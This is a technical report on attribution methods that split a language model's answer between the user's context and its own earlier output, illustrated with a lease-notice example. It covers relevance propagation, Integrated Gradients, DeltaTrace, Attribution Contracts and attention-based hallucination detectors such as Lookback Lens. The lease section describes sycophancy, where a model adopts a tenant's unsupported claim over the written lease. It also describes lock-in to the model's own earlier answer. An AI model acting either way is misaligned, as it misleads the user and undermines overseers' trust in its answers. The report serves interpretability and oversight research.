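# Measuring whether a language model's answer rests on the user's context or on its own earlier output

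## What the question means and why it is hard to answer

A large language model is a program that continues text. It reads a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), computes a probability for every token that could come next, picks one, appends it to the sequence and starts over. Researchers call such models autoregressive. Stanford's *Introduction to Large Language Models*, a set of lecture slides, gives the procedure in two steps: hand the model a prompt, then let it produce tokens one at a time, each depending on the prompt and on whatever it has produced so far. For a prompt $x$ and a response of $T$ tokens, the probability of the response is a product of next-token probabilities:

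$$p(y_1,\dots,y_T\mid x)=p(y_1\mid x)\cdot p(y_2\mid x,\,y_1)\cdots p(y_T\mid x,\,y_1,\dots,y_{T-1})$$

The probability of any token $y_t$ depends on the prompt and on every token the model wrote before it. Nguyen (2026) points out in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* that each generated token is an output at the step that produces it and an input at every later step. An answer may therefore come partly from the model's own earlier words, which themselves depended on the prompt and on any words the model wrote before them.

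A conversation works the same way. Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation*, the manual of a widely used software library for running models, explains that a chat is still one sequence of tokens, with control tokens to mark whose turn is whose. By the time a model answers a third question, its first two answers sit in the same sequence as the user's messages. It is therefore useful to sort the sequence by who wrote it:

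$$p(y_t\mid C,\,O_{<t})$$

The context, $C$, is all the text the model was given and did not write: the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions), user messages, documents and the results of any tools the model calls. The prior output, $O_{<t}$, is everything the model wrote before the token in question, in this turn or earlier ones, including any written reasoning before the answer. Papers on the subject often divide the text differently. For instance, *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) separates the user's query from the context and counts only the current response as the model's own text.

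Earlier output changes a model's later answers, as Armstrong (2026) shows in *Written Once, Read Differently*. He asked 22 models with downloadable weights to answer pairs of different yes/no questions about the same thing, such as whether chess is a sport and then whether it is mainly a hobby. He set the first answer to Yes in one conversation and No in the other, and measured how far the log-odds of Yes on the second question moved. The two conversations differ in only one token, so any difference in the second answer must come from that token. Across 3,600 such pairs, the first answer shifted the second, although nobody had asked the model to be consistent. Because Armstrong supplied the first answer, the experiment measures the effect of text placed in the model's turn, rather than text the model generated.

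The effect also occurs in ordinary use. Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, describe a user who asked for code to plot data with a method called UMAP, then three turns later asked for code using t-SNE instead. With its earlier reply in the context, the model carried over a distance setting from the UMAP code and introduced a bug. Without that reply, it wrote correct code.

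Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, replayed 2,973 conversations with every earlier assistant reply replaced by the word "Acknowledged", and average scores rose by only 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1. They then picked 237 conversations in which the model had done worse than when it got the whole task at once, and replaced one reply at a time. Most replacements changed nothing, but 63.7% of the conversations contained at least one reply whose replacement helped. The influence of earlier output seems to be concentrated in a few replies, so a method that can find them would be useful.

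### The source that is not in the text

Such a method produces an attribution, which is a score for how much each part of the input contributed to a given output. The context share is the fraction of the total score that falls on the context, and the self share is the fraction that falls on the model's prior output.

Attention is an obvious candidate for the scores. It is the mechanism by which a model moves information between positions in the sequence. At each layer, several attention heads each assign a weight to every token so far. Each head's weights sum to one, and the head mixes in information from each token in proportion to that token's weight, so the weights already look like shares.

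But a model can also answer from what it learned in training. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (Augenstein, 2026) defines parametric knowledge as knowledge encoded in the model's weights during training. This knowledge has no position in the sequence, so it can't be attributed to any token.

Lu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *TPA*, show how much a two-way split leaves out. They read off the probability of the next token from the model's internal state before and after each component acts, and count the difference as that component's contribution. The part due to attention they then hand out to the input tokens according to the attention weights. The result is seven terms that sum exactly to the final probability:

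$$p(y_t)=\Delta_{\text{query}}+\Delta_{\text{documents}}+\Delta_{\text{past}}+\Delta_{\text{current}}+\Delta_{\text{FFN}}+\Delta_{\text{norm}}+\Delta_{\text{embedding}}$$

The first four terms are for text, namely the user's query, the retrieved documents, the tokens generated earlier and the most recent token. The other three are for the feed-forward layers (FFN) that process each position separately, a final rescaling step, and the initial numerical encoding of the current token. Context share and self share use only the text terms and rescale them to sum to one, even when the text contributed almost nothing. Cohen-Wang and colleagues instead want an attribution method to give no part of the context credit if the model answered from its training.

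$\Delta_{\text{FFN}}$ may not measure the share of parametric knowledge. Earlier work that Lu and colleagues build on locates such knowledge in the feed-forward layers, but Augenstein's group could remove most of the neurons they studied there without much change in the model's predictions. A behavioural definition avoids the question of location. *Lost-in-the-Later* (2025) counts whatever the context entails as contextual and everything else in the output as parametric. This is easy to apply, but it classifies an answer by its content, so a fact that the model knew from training and that also appears in the document counts as contextual, whichever source the model used.

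### The lease

Suppose a month-to-month tenant asks an assistant how much notice the landlord must give to end the tenancy. The assistant says 30 days. The tenant then pastes the lease, which requires 60 days, and adds, "I'm sure it's 90." The assistant now has to answer again.

If the model answers 60, it agrees with the document. If it answers 90, it has presumably followed the tenant's insistence, since 90 appears nowhere else. If it answers 30, the number may come from its own earlier turn or from a default learned in training. According to Nolo's *State Rules on Notice Required to Change or Terminate a Month-to-Month Tenancy*, a legal guide, landlords in most US states must give 30 days' notice, so that number probably appears many times in a model's training data. The 30 in the earlier turn very likely came from the same default, as there was no lease in the conversation yet. An answer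 of 60 could also come from training, because 60 days is the rule in Delaware.

The answer 90 would be sycophancy, which means moving towards a user's stated view further than the evidence offered for it warrants. This definition follows *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026), which describes sycophancy as a faulty form of a useful process. Models should revise their answers when they receive new information, but a sycophantic model gives a bare assertion too much weight. If the tenant had pasted a signed amendment that raised the period to 90 days, the same answer would have been fine.

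The answer 30 would be an example of lock-in, in which a model keeps to its own earlier answer or line of reasoning when later evidence should change it. The term comes from *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026), which describes models that commit to a wrong hypothesis and hold on to it through further reasoning. In one case, a model gave the same wrong answer to a logic puzzle with full confidence, both without reasoning and with a small amount of reasoning. This suggests lock-in, but a model that falls back on the same wrong default each time would produce the same result.

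Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, separate the two better because they varied whether the model could see its first answer. They asked Gemma 3 12B, a small Google model, to choose between two latitudes for a city, then showed it advice attributed to another model and let it choose again. The advice agreed with the first choice, opposed it or was blank, and its stated accuracy ranged from 50% to 100%. They ran every combination with the first choice visible and with it hidden. The model changed its answer in 32.5% of trials when its first choice was hidden and in 13.1% when it was visible. Not all of that difference is lock-in, since some trials came with no advice, and sticking to the first choice is sensible in those. The study also found that models give advice against their first choice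 far more weight than advice in its favour, and more than Bayes' rule would allow. So the same model could plausibly fail the tenant either by repeating 30 or by accepting 90 too readily.

Ignored evidence is relevant material in the context that should affect the answer but doesn't. Augenstein reports that models often ignore context that conflicts with what they learned in training. Her group also found that altered passages sway models more easily on facts that never change than on facts that change regularly, even though a fresh document is most useful for the second kind. In the lease example, ignored evidence overlaps with the other two failures. A model that answers 90 may have ignored the lease, or the lease may have made 60 more likely but not enough to change the answer.

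All this suggests a simple hypothesis, which the rest of the report tests: each failure leaves its own mark on the shares.

| Answer | Possible origin | Failure | Expected mark |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60 | the lease, or a default that happens to match | none | high share on the lease |
| 90 | the tenant's insistence | sycophancy | high share on the tenant's claim |
| 30 | the model's first reply, or a default from training | lock-in | high self share |
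| 30 or 90 | anything but the lease | ignored evidence | low share on the lease |

The total context share cannot distinguish 60 from 90, because the lease and the tenant's claim are both context. Testing the hypothesis requires separate scores for the lease and the claim.

### Cause, support and warrant

"Does the answer rest on the lease?" can mean that the lease caused the answer, that the lease supports it, or that the model was right to rely on the lease. In *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*, Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023) criticize researchers for using "attribution" for both of the first two. They call a source contributive if it influenced the model to produce the output, and corroborative if it supports the output. Their contributive sources were training documents. Cohen-Wang and colleagues applied the distinction to the context,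 where a simple test for contribution is to remove a passage. If the passage caused the response, the probability of that response should change substantially.

A source can cause an answer without supporting it, and the reverse also happens. Suppose the lease also gives the landlord 30 days to return the deposit, and the model takes its answer of 30 from that clause. The lease then caused the answer but does not support it, and a tool that looks only for supporting passages would find nothing. If the model instead answers 60 because it draws on Delaware law, the lease supports the answer but did not cause it.

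A source can cause an answer without warranting it. The tenant's message may well have caused the answer of 90 days, but it supports that answer only in the sense that "according to the tenant, it is 90 days" is true, which gives the model little reason to set aside a written clause. Shapira and colleagues judge warrant by the support available at the time. By that standard, a model does nothing wrong by trusting a convincing amendment that later proves to be forged, but it does go wrong if it yields to mere insistence, even if the tenant turns out to be right. The document should not always take priority either. *Task Matters* (2025) concludes that blindly following the context can do harm, and so can relying only on parametric knowledge. If the lease had set 5 days in a state that requires 30, a good answer would have to draw on both the lease and the law. Augenstein lists the question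 of when context should override training as a gap in current research.

Philosophers call the link between a belief and the reason a person holds it the basing relation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Basing Relation* uses the term to distinguish the reasons for which a person holds a belief from good reasons the person has but does not use. Basing is generally thought necessary for a justified belief but not sufficient, since a person can base a belief on a bad reason. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) applies the idea to language models with the example of a student who gets the right answer while ignoring the teacher's explanation, and so does not know it. The comparison requires only an answer and a list of possible sources, so it can be used without assuming that models have beliefs.

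The usual analysis of basing is causal, and its difficulties, including overdetermination, apply here too. The encyclopedia describes a table with four legs at the corners and a fifth in the middle, where either the four or the fifth alone would hold it up. The answer 30 may likewise have two sufficient causes, the assistant's first reply and the default from training. If we delete the reply, the default still yields 30, so a removal test would find that the reply had no effect.

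It is also hard to say what an answer rests on when it comes at the end of a chain of reasoning. On Kevin McCain's account, one of those in the encyclopedia, only the direct cause of a belief counts as its basis. McCain considers the objection that this cuts a conclusion off from premises several steps back, and replies that the conclusion still depends on those premises even if it is not based on them. The same problem arises when a model writes "the lease sets 60 days" and then answers 60, because the nearest cause of the answer is the model's own sentence. The lease can look unimportant when that sentence is held fixed, which measures the lease's direct influence, and decisive when the sentence can change too, which measures its total influence. Nguyen uses the term "self-attribution fallacy" for treating a high self share as proof that the context did not matter.

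The source of an answer matters in practice to people who oversee AI systems. Lu and colleagues mention wrong medication doses, invented case citations that led courts to impose sanctions, and autonomous agents whose unsupported intermediate answers feed into later actions. Reading the answer alone will not always reveal the fault, and the remedy depends on the cause. If 30 came from the assistant's first reply, starting a fresh conversation with the lease at the top should fix the error. If it came from training, the assistant may well produce 30 again in the fresh conversation, and in the next tenant's conversation too. And if 60 came from Delaware law, the assistant will look reliable until someone pastes in a lease that sets 45.

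## Dividing one prediction into shares

The first attempts to divide a prediction between given text and generated text came from machine translation. In a typical translation model of the late 2010s, an encoder read the source sentence and a decoder wrote the translation token by token, using both the encoder's output and the tokens already written. The source sentence was the context, and the unfinished translation, called the target prefix, was the model's earlier output. These models sometimes hallucinated, producing fluent sentences with little connection to the source. Researchers usually blamed too much influence from the target prefix, but they could not measure that influence directly.

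Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2020), in *Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation*, built one from layerwise relevance propagation, a technique first developed for computer vision. It starts from the logit, the raw score that a model gives a token before it converts scores into probabilities. The logit counts as the total relevance, and the method passes it backwards through the network, one layer at a time, until it reaches the input tokens. The total has to stay the same at every layer, which is the conservation rule:

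$$f=\sum_i R_i^{(L)}=\dots=\sum_i R_i^{(2)}=\sum_i R_i^{(1)}$$

Here $f$ is the logit, $R_i^{(l)}$ is the relevance of neuron $i$ in layer $l$, and layer 1 is the input. To keep the total constant, each neuron $j$ passes all its relevance down to the neurons that fed into it, in fractions $v_{ij}$ that sum to one:

$$R_i^{(l)}=\sum_j v_{ij}\,R_j^{(l+1)},\qquad \sum_i v_{ij}=1$$

Versions of the method differ in how they set the fractions. Suppose a neuron has a relevance of 1, and three inputs contributed 3, 1 and −2 to its value of 2. The simplest rule divides each contribution by the sum, so the inputs receive 1.5, 0.5 and −1. Voita and her colleagues used a rule that weights positive and negative contributions separately. They set the weights to 1 for positive and 0 for negative, so only positive contributions count at each step, and the inputs receive 0.75, 0.25 and 0. They had also tried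 weights of one half each, which would give 0.375, 0.125 and 0.5, because this rule turns negative contributions into positive relevance. They dropped that version because the resulting heatmaps did not look reasonable to them.

Some parts of the network, such as the step that computes attention weights, do not fit this rule, and there they used a linear approximation. At every decoder layer some relevance leaks into the encoder, but the total over source and prefix tokens together stays constant. If that total is set to 1, the relevance of the two groups gives the context share and the self share at step $t$:

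$$R_t(\text{source})+R_t(\text{prefix})=1$$

In English-to-French translation, averaged over 1,000 sentence pairs, the source share fell as the translation went on. Voita and colleagues had expected this, because a longer prefix leaves less doubt about which source words to use next and makes fluency harder to maintain. When they gave the model a prefix from an unrelated French sentence, the source share dropped sharply at all positions, even if the prefix was only one token long. Models relied more on the source when they were trained on more data, or with a method that scores the model's own translations instead of only training on human ones. These results fit the usual explanation of hallucinations, that the model relies too little on the source, but they support it only indirectly, because the experiments did not compare hallucinated translations with sound ones.

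Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Opening the Black Box of Neural Machine Translation*, made that comparison with a method called ALTI+. The output of an attention layer at one position is a sum of vectors, one for each position it read from, plus some constants. ALTI+ measures how far each vector lies from the sum, treats closer vectors as larger contributions, and rescales the contributions to add up to one. This gives a table of contributions for each layer. Multiplying the tables through the layers adds up the contributions along every path from an input token to the output.

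To produce hallucinations, they inserted a marker for an unknown word into the target prefix of a German-to-English model. They then kept the cases in which the translation had scored at least 20 without the marker and at most 3 with it on BLEU, a 100-point measure of overlap with a human translation. In these cases the model largely ignored the source. The drop may come partly from the odd prefix itself, though, because every hallucination in the experiment had one. (Whether a low source share can detect hallucinations that arise by themselves is a question for the section on ignored evidence.)

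ALTI+ also leaves out the last step, in which the model turns its internal state into a score, or logit, for each word. It therefore measures what went into the state but can't explain why one word scored higher than another. *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (2023) introduced a successor, ALTI-Logit, which divides the logit itself and works on models such as GPT-2 that process the prompt and their own output as one sequence. It can also divide the difference between two logits. In one example, GPT-2 chose between a singular and a plural verb, and the method traced the correct choice to the noun "report", the head of the subject. For the lease, an overseer could use this to investigate why the model scored 60 above 30, which is closer to what they want to know than why 60 was likely at all.

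Researchers still use relevance methods for two-way splits. *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (2026) sums relevance separately for perceptual tokens and text tokens, then tries to shift relevance towards the perceptual tokens as the model writes.

### The same total, divided differently

Conservation fixes the total relevance but not how it is divided. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates this with the product $2\times3\times4=24$. AttnLRP, a recent version of relevance propagation, splits a product's relevance equally between its two factors. If the network computes $(2\times3)\times4$, the 4 gets 12 and the 2 and the 3 get 6 each. If it computes $2\times(3\times4)$, the 2 gets 12 and the 3 and the 4 get 6 each. Suppose the 2 and the 3 came from the context and the 4 from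 the prior output. The context share would be 50% in the first case and 75% in the second, although both networks compute the same function.

Removing one number at a time avoids this problem, because setting any one of the three to zero lowers the result by 24 however the network does the multiplication. But the three effects add up to 72, so they are not shares of the 24 in any ordinary sense.

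Attention multiplies weights by content, so products like this occur throughout a language model. Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, raise a more basic objection to Voita's version, that it does not conserve relevance inside the attention layer and can be numerically unstable. They also point out that the constants a network adds at each layer absorb some relevance, so the token scores add up exactly to the logit only if all those constants are zero. ALTI-Logit leaves a larger remainder because it does not trace the feed-forward layers' contributions back to any token. That part of the logit is not assigned to any text, like the feed-forward term in Lu and colleagues' decomposition.

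### Integrated Gradients

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) had already criticized relevance propagation because that method can give different scores to two networks whose outputs always match. The paper's alternative, Integrated Gradients, uses only the gradient, which measures how fast the output changes as each input changes.

The gradient at the actual input can be misleading. Take a function that rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and stays at 1 afterwards. At $x=2$ the gradient is zero, which would suggest that $x$ does not matter, even though the output would be 0 without it. Integrated Gradients avoids this by starting from a baseline $x'$ that stands for the absence of the input. It moves in a straight line from the baseline to the real input and accumulates the gradient on the way:

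$$A_i=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial F\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

In the example, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second, so the integral is one half. Multiplying by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1, which is exactly how much the output changed. This holds in general for sufficiently smooth functions and is known as completeness:

$$\sum_i A_i=F(x)-F(x')$$

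The scores therefore divide a difference from the baseline, so changing the baseline changes the amount divided. For text, Sundararajan and colleagues suggest replacing each token's embedding (the list of numbers that represents it) with zeros. For the product above, the formula with a zero baseline gives each factor 8, however the network groups them, so the context share is 67%.

Even so, the straight path is a choice. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function that returns the smaller of two inputs, with inputs 1 and 3 and a baseline of zero for both. Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to the first input because it alone determines the result along the path. The Shapley-Shubik method averages over the orders in which the inputs could change from zero to their actual values, and gives each input half. Sundararajan and colleagues call the preference between these results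 "somewhat subjective". An answer to the tenant likewise needs both the lease and the tenant's question, and how much credit each gets depends partly on the choice of method.

### From signed scores to shares

Integrated Gradients can produce negative scores, which normally don't make sense as shares. Suppose the assistant replies "Your lease requires 60 days", and an attribution method gives the following scores for the token "60". The numbers are invented, and all other text scores zero.

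| Text | Written by | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lease clause | not the model | +4 |
| Tenant's claim of 90 days | not the model | −1 |
| Assistant's earlier answer of 30 days | the model | −2 |
| "Your lease requires" | the model | +3 |

The scores sum to 4. There are at least three ways to turn them into a context share and a self share:

| Method | Context total | Prior output total | Context share | Self share |
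| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Signed scores | 3 | 1 | 75% | 25% |
| Absolute values | 5 | 5 | 50% | 50% |
| Positive scores only | 4 | 3 | 57% | 43% |

The signed shares compare net effects, the absolute shares compare how much each side affected the score in either direction, and the positive-only shares compare only the effects that raised the score. A self share is therefore hard to interpret unless the method is stated.

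Suppose the earlier answer of 30 counted more heavily against 60, with a score of −4. The signed shares become 150% and −50%, which no longer work as shares. The positive-only shares stay the same. With absolute values, the self share rises to 58%, although the prior output as a whole now makes 60 less likely. The model gave the right answer here despite its earlier one, so a high absolute self share doesn't necessarily indicate lock-in, because it can't distinguish a model that repeats itself from one that corrects itself.

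The shares also depend on the size of the pieces. In the first example, adding the scores of the two pieces of prior output before dropping negative scores lowers the positive-only self share from 43% to between 20% and 25%, depending on whether the context scores are also added together first.

Liang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *DELTATRACE*, keep the signs. Their method runs the model twice on the same response $y$, once with the original prompt and once with the selected prompt tokens replaced by an end-of-sequence marker. It then divides the difference in log-probability among those tokens:

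$$\sum_i A_i=\log p(y\mid x_{\text{original}})-\log p(y\mid x_{\text{masked}})$$

A token with a positive $A_i$ supports the response, and one with a negative $A_i$ opposes it. To divide the difference among the tokens, DeltaTrace works backwards through the network, but replaces the gradient at each operation with the slope of the line between the two runs. For the function that levels off at 1, the slope between $x=0$ and $x=2$ is one half, and multiplying it by the change of 2 in $x$ gives the full change of 1. When both factors of a product change, the method splits their joint effect equally between them.

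Liang and colleagues tested the scores by ranking tokens by signed score, masking the highest-ranked ones step by step, and measuring how quickly the response became less likely. With Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, DeltaTrace did best of seven methods on 10 of 13 retrieval and reasoning tasks. A second test compared the remaining probability with the remaining share of attribution. To compute these shares, they set all negative scores to zero, even though DeltaTrace is designed around signed scores. DeltaTrace did best on 11 of the 13 tasks in this test.

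DeltaTrace gives no self share for the current response, because the response is identical in both runs and so scores zero. An earlier assistant turn is part of the prompt, so a user could presumably mask it too. In the lease example, the old answer of 30 would then get its own score, but the words "Your lease requires" would still score zero.

### The Attribution Contract

Nguyen argues that an attribution needs not only a method for calculating scores but also a statement of what it is supposed to explain, which he calls its Attribution Contract. The contract has five parts, whose initials spell SCOPE.

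| Part | What it specifies | In the lease example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score | the quantity to divide | the logit of "60", or its probability |
| Conditioning | what stays fixed | the words "Your lease requires" |
| Output | what to explain | the token "60", or the whole reply |
| Process | how the model generates text | one token after another |
| Eligible features | which text can receive a score | the prompt alone, or the prior output too |

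Fixed text stays in the model's input and can still affect the prediction, but it receives no score. In Nguyen's example, a model is translating "The dog is black" into French and has written "Le chien est". If all earlier text is scored, the scores for the next word, "noir", concentrate on those three French words, since they help predict what kind of word comes next. If the French words are fixed and only the prompt is scored, the scores concentrate on "black". Both results are valid, but the first explains the prediction using all the text before it, while the second explains which part of the prompt mattered, given what the model had already written.

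The self-attribution fallacy is reading the first kind of result as if it were the second. Nguyen describes someone trying to find out why a summary contains a fact that is missing from the source document. An attribution over all the text gives most of the score to the summary's own preceding words and little to the document. These scores only show which tokens helped predict the next one, so a misleading passage in the document may still have led to the error. It would be a mistake to conclude from them that the model made up the fact from its own words and that the document played no part. The person can look for a misleading passage by holding the summary fixed up to the error and attributing the error to the document alone. The distinction matters in practice because one result suggests changing how the model generates text and the other suggests looking for a problem in the document.

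Nguyen's remedy holds the earlier words fixed, so its scores measure only the document's direct influence. If the passage misled the model three sentences earlier, and the current error follows from what the model wrote then, the passage may still score low. Nguyen acknowledges in a footnote that the scores add up to the prompt's contribution given the earlier words and do not cover the model's total behaviour.

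He measured how much the choice of eligible text matters using OLMoE, a small open model, and 120 questions from Natural Questions, a public set of factual questions. The model wrote answers of up to 16 tokens, and he used Integrated Gradients, with zeros as the baseline, to attribute the logit of each generated token to all the text before it. He then added up the absolute values of the scores:

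| Text | Share of absolute attribution |
| --- | --- |
| Prior output | 29% |
| Question | 25% |
| System prompt | 10% |
| Chat-template tokens | 36% |

The template tokens are mostly the chat's control tokens. Much of their share falls on the first token, an attention sink that gets a high score but carries no content. The template counts as context because the model did not write it, so the context share is 71% and the self share is 29%. If the template is left out because it has no content, the self share rises to 45%. The shares are based on absolute values, so they don't show how much of the prior output made the next token more likely and how much made it less likely.

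Nguyen then fixed the prior output and made only the prompt eligible, which changed the ranking of the prompt tokens. The rank correlation between the old and new rankings was 0.63, where 1 would mean identical order, and the two top-five lists overlapped by 56% on average. The ranking would have stayed the same if the change had only removed 29% of the total and left the rest in proportion. So it isn't enough to calculate scores for all the text and then ignore the ones on the prior output.

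For comparison, Nguyen kept everything else the same and switched between the token's logit, its probability and the logarithm of its probability. The rank correlations between the three ranged from 0.47 to 0.62, so the choice of score changed the ranking at least as much as excluding the prior output did. This supports his view that every part of the contract needs to be stated, but it also suggests that prompt rankings from this method are fragile in general.

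Completeness also failed. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many feed-forward blocks. Along the path from the baseline to the real input, the router keeps changing its selection, and each change makes the output jump, which the gradient does not capture. In a test on 60 questions, the median gap between the sum of the scores and the actual change in the logit was 56% of that change with 20 steps along the path, 121% with 50 and 47% with 200. A share of 29% is harder to interpret when the total may be off by about half. When Nguyen froze the router's selection, the gap with 200 steps fell to 17%.

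The order of the scores was still informative. Deleting tokens in order of score lowered the logit faster than deleting them in random order for 91% of the generated tokens, and adding them back in order of score did better than random order for 78%. The size of the completeness gap was only weakly related to these results. This is some evidence that the method can find important tokens even when its scores do not add up properly, but the context share and self share depend on the sums of those scores.

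The study has other limits, most of which Nguyen states himself. All the results come from Integrated Gradients, and the 29% comes from one model that wrote short answers to factual questions. There were no pasted documents or earlier assistant turns, so the figure can't be applied to a conversation like the tenant's. The contract also doesn't determine which question to ask. Prior output needs to be eligible when the question is whether the assistant repeated itself, but may not need to be when the question is which clause of the lease mattered.

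### Longer answers

Cho, Roh and Kim (2026), in *Shared Semantics, Divergent Mechanisms*, measured how the split changes as an answer gets longer. They took five sampled answers to each of 40 prompts from AmbigQA, a set of ambiguous factual questions, and analysed up to 32 positions per answer in Qwen3-4B. They used a separately trained network to pick out features, which are patterns of activity inside the feed-forward layers, and scored each feature by multiplying its activation by its gradient. Then they added up the absolute scores separately for features on prompt tokens and features on tokens the model had generated.

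The prompt dominated the early and middle positions. The generated text caught up at around the 25th token, and by the 30th the split was about 45% for the prompt and 55% for the model's own output. Voita and colleagues had found a trend in the same direction in translation six years earlier, using a quite different method.

The prompt continues to matter as the answer gets longer. In a related measurement, Cho and colleagues found that at the 31st token, the total size of the prompt's scores was still more than half its peak. The prompt's share falls faster than this total because the model's own text keeps accumulating. By the 30th position, 29 generated tokens can receive a score, probably more than the number of tokens in many of the questions. Voita and colleagues compared only sentences of equal length because they considered comparisons across different lengths unreliable.

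A self share of 55% may therefore be ordinary at the 30th token but unusual at the fifth. If one assistant replies "60 days" and another first restates the tenant's question and explains what a notice period is, the second will probably have a higher self share at the token "60", even if both took the number from the lease. A fair comparison would need answers of similar length, with the number at about the same position.

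## Using attention weights as the measure

Relevance propagation and Integrated Gradients need extra computation after the model has written its answer. Attention weights need much less, because the model computes them anyway as it writes.

An attention head turns each token into three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. It multiplies the query at the current position $t$ with the key of every token so far, which gives one score per token. A function called softmax then converts the scores into weights:

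$$\alpha_{t,i}=\frac{\exp(q_t\cdot k_i/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{j\le t}\exp(q_t\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})},\qquad \text{output}_t=\sum_{i\le t}\alpha_{t,i}\,v_i$$

Here $d$ is the length of the key. LLaMA-2-7B, a Meta model from 2023, has 1,024 heads, so it produces 1,024 sets of weights for every token it writes. *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026), which studies models that reason about images, reports that reading these weights adds almost no overhead.

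The simplest attribution method of this kind, a baseline in *AttnTrace* (2025), scores a passage by the average attention weight between the passage's tokens and the output's tokens. This would give the lease and the tenant's claim separate scores, as the hypothesis about the three failures requires.

Reading attention requires access to the model's internals. For a closed model, an overseer could run the same conversation through an open one and read its attention instead, but this is risky. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) deleted sentences from yes/no questions and their passages, and found that models agreed less about which sentences mattered than about the answers.

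### Lookback Lens

In *Lookback Lens*, Chuang, Qiu and colleagues (2024) compared a model's attention to the context with its attention to the text it is currently writing. They wanted to detect contextual hallucinations, in which the context contains the right facts but the model writes something they don't support. They hypothesized that these hallucinations are related to how much the model attends to the context relative to its own words.

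Suppose the context has $N$ tokens and the model has already written $t-1$. For each head, they take the average weight per token on each side, where $\alpha_i$ is the head's weight on token $i$:

$$\bar a_{\text{context}}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i\le N}\alpha_i,\qquad \bar a_{\text{new}}=\frac{1}{t-1}\sum_{i>N}\alpha_i$$

The lookback ratio is the context's part of the two averages:

$$\mathrm{LR}=\frac{\bar a_{\text{context}}}{\bar a_{\text{context}}+\bar a_{\text{new}}}$$

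The context here means everything before the current response, which in the lease conversation includes the assistant's own earlier answer of 30 days. A model that copies 30 from that answer could therefore have a high lookback ratio, even though it is repeating itself.

The ratios then go through three steps. At each generated token, the method collects the ratios of all heads into one vector $\mathbf{v}_t$. It averages these vectors over a span of text to get $\bar{\mathbf{v}}$. A logistic regression classifier, the Lookback Lens itself, then multiplies each head's average by a learned coefficient, adds a constant and converts the result into a probability:

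$$P(\text{factual}\mid\bar{\mathbf{v}})=\sigma(\mathbf{w}^{\top}\bar{\mathbf{v}}+b)$$

To get training data, Chuang and colleagues had LLaMA-2-7B-Chat summarize 1,000 news articles and answer 2,655 questions from Natural Questions. Each question came with three documents, and the middle one contained the answer. GPT-4o judged 49.6% of the summaries and 67.8% of the answers correct, and marked the unsupported spans in the rest. Human annotators agreed with its judgements on 97% of 70 sampled summaries and 94% of 50 sampled answers.

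The results below are AUROC scores, which give the probability, as a percentage, that a detector ranks a randomly chosen sound span above a randomly chosen hallucinated one. A score of 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. The comparison classifier uses the model's internal state at layer 28 instead of attention.

| Detector | Trained on | Same task | Other task | Other task, 8-token windows |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
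| Lookback Lens | questions | 91.2 | 85.3 | 66.1 |
| Lookback Lens | summaries | 88.8 | 82.0 | 66.0 |
| Internal state | questions | 91.4 | 83.6 | 57.7 |
| Internal state | summaries | 83.3 | 84.7 | 58.8 |

For the first two columns of scores, GPT-4o's annotations marked the start and end of each span. A live monitor would not have those boundaries, so the last column, where the detector judges every window of eight tokens, is closer to real use. In that column, the Lookback Lens transferred better than the internal-state classifier, but its score of 66 is not far above chance.

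Chuang and colleagues also moved the detector to LLaMA-2-13B without retraining it. The larger model has 1,600 heads, so they fitted a linear map from those to the original 1,024. On marked spans from the task it had not trained on, the transferred detector scored 73.5 for summaries and 78.2 for questions, against 84.0 and 84.3 for a detector trained on the larger model. (How it does on newer models is a matter for the section on oversight tools.)

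### Totals and averages

Lookback Lens averages attention per token, whereas a context share sums it. Suppose a head places 0.6 of its attention on 900 context tokens, 0.3 on 100 generated tokens, and the remaining 0.1 on a token with no useful content, which we leave out for now.

| Measure | Context | Generated text | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sum | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.67 |
| Average per token | 0.00067 | 0.003 | 0.18 |

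The summed ratio suggests that the head relies mainly on the context, while the averaged ratio suggests that it relies mainly on the model's own text. Both ratios correctly describe the same weights. The context received twice as much attention in total, but the average generated token received 4.5 times as much as the average context token.

The two ratios also have different neutral points. If the head spread its attention evenly over the 1,000 tokens, the summed ratio would be 0.9 and the averaged ratio 0.5. Measured against these values, both ratios in the example are low, so the conflict comes from judging both against 0.5. Anyone who knows the two lengths can convert one into the other, where $S$ is the summed attention on each side:

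$$\frac{\mathrm{LR}}{1-\mathrm{LR}}=\frac{S_{\text{context}}}{S_{\text{new}}}\cdot\frac{t-1}{N}$$

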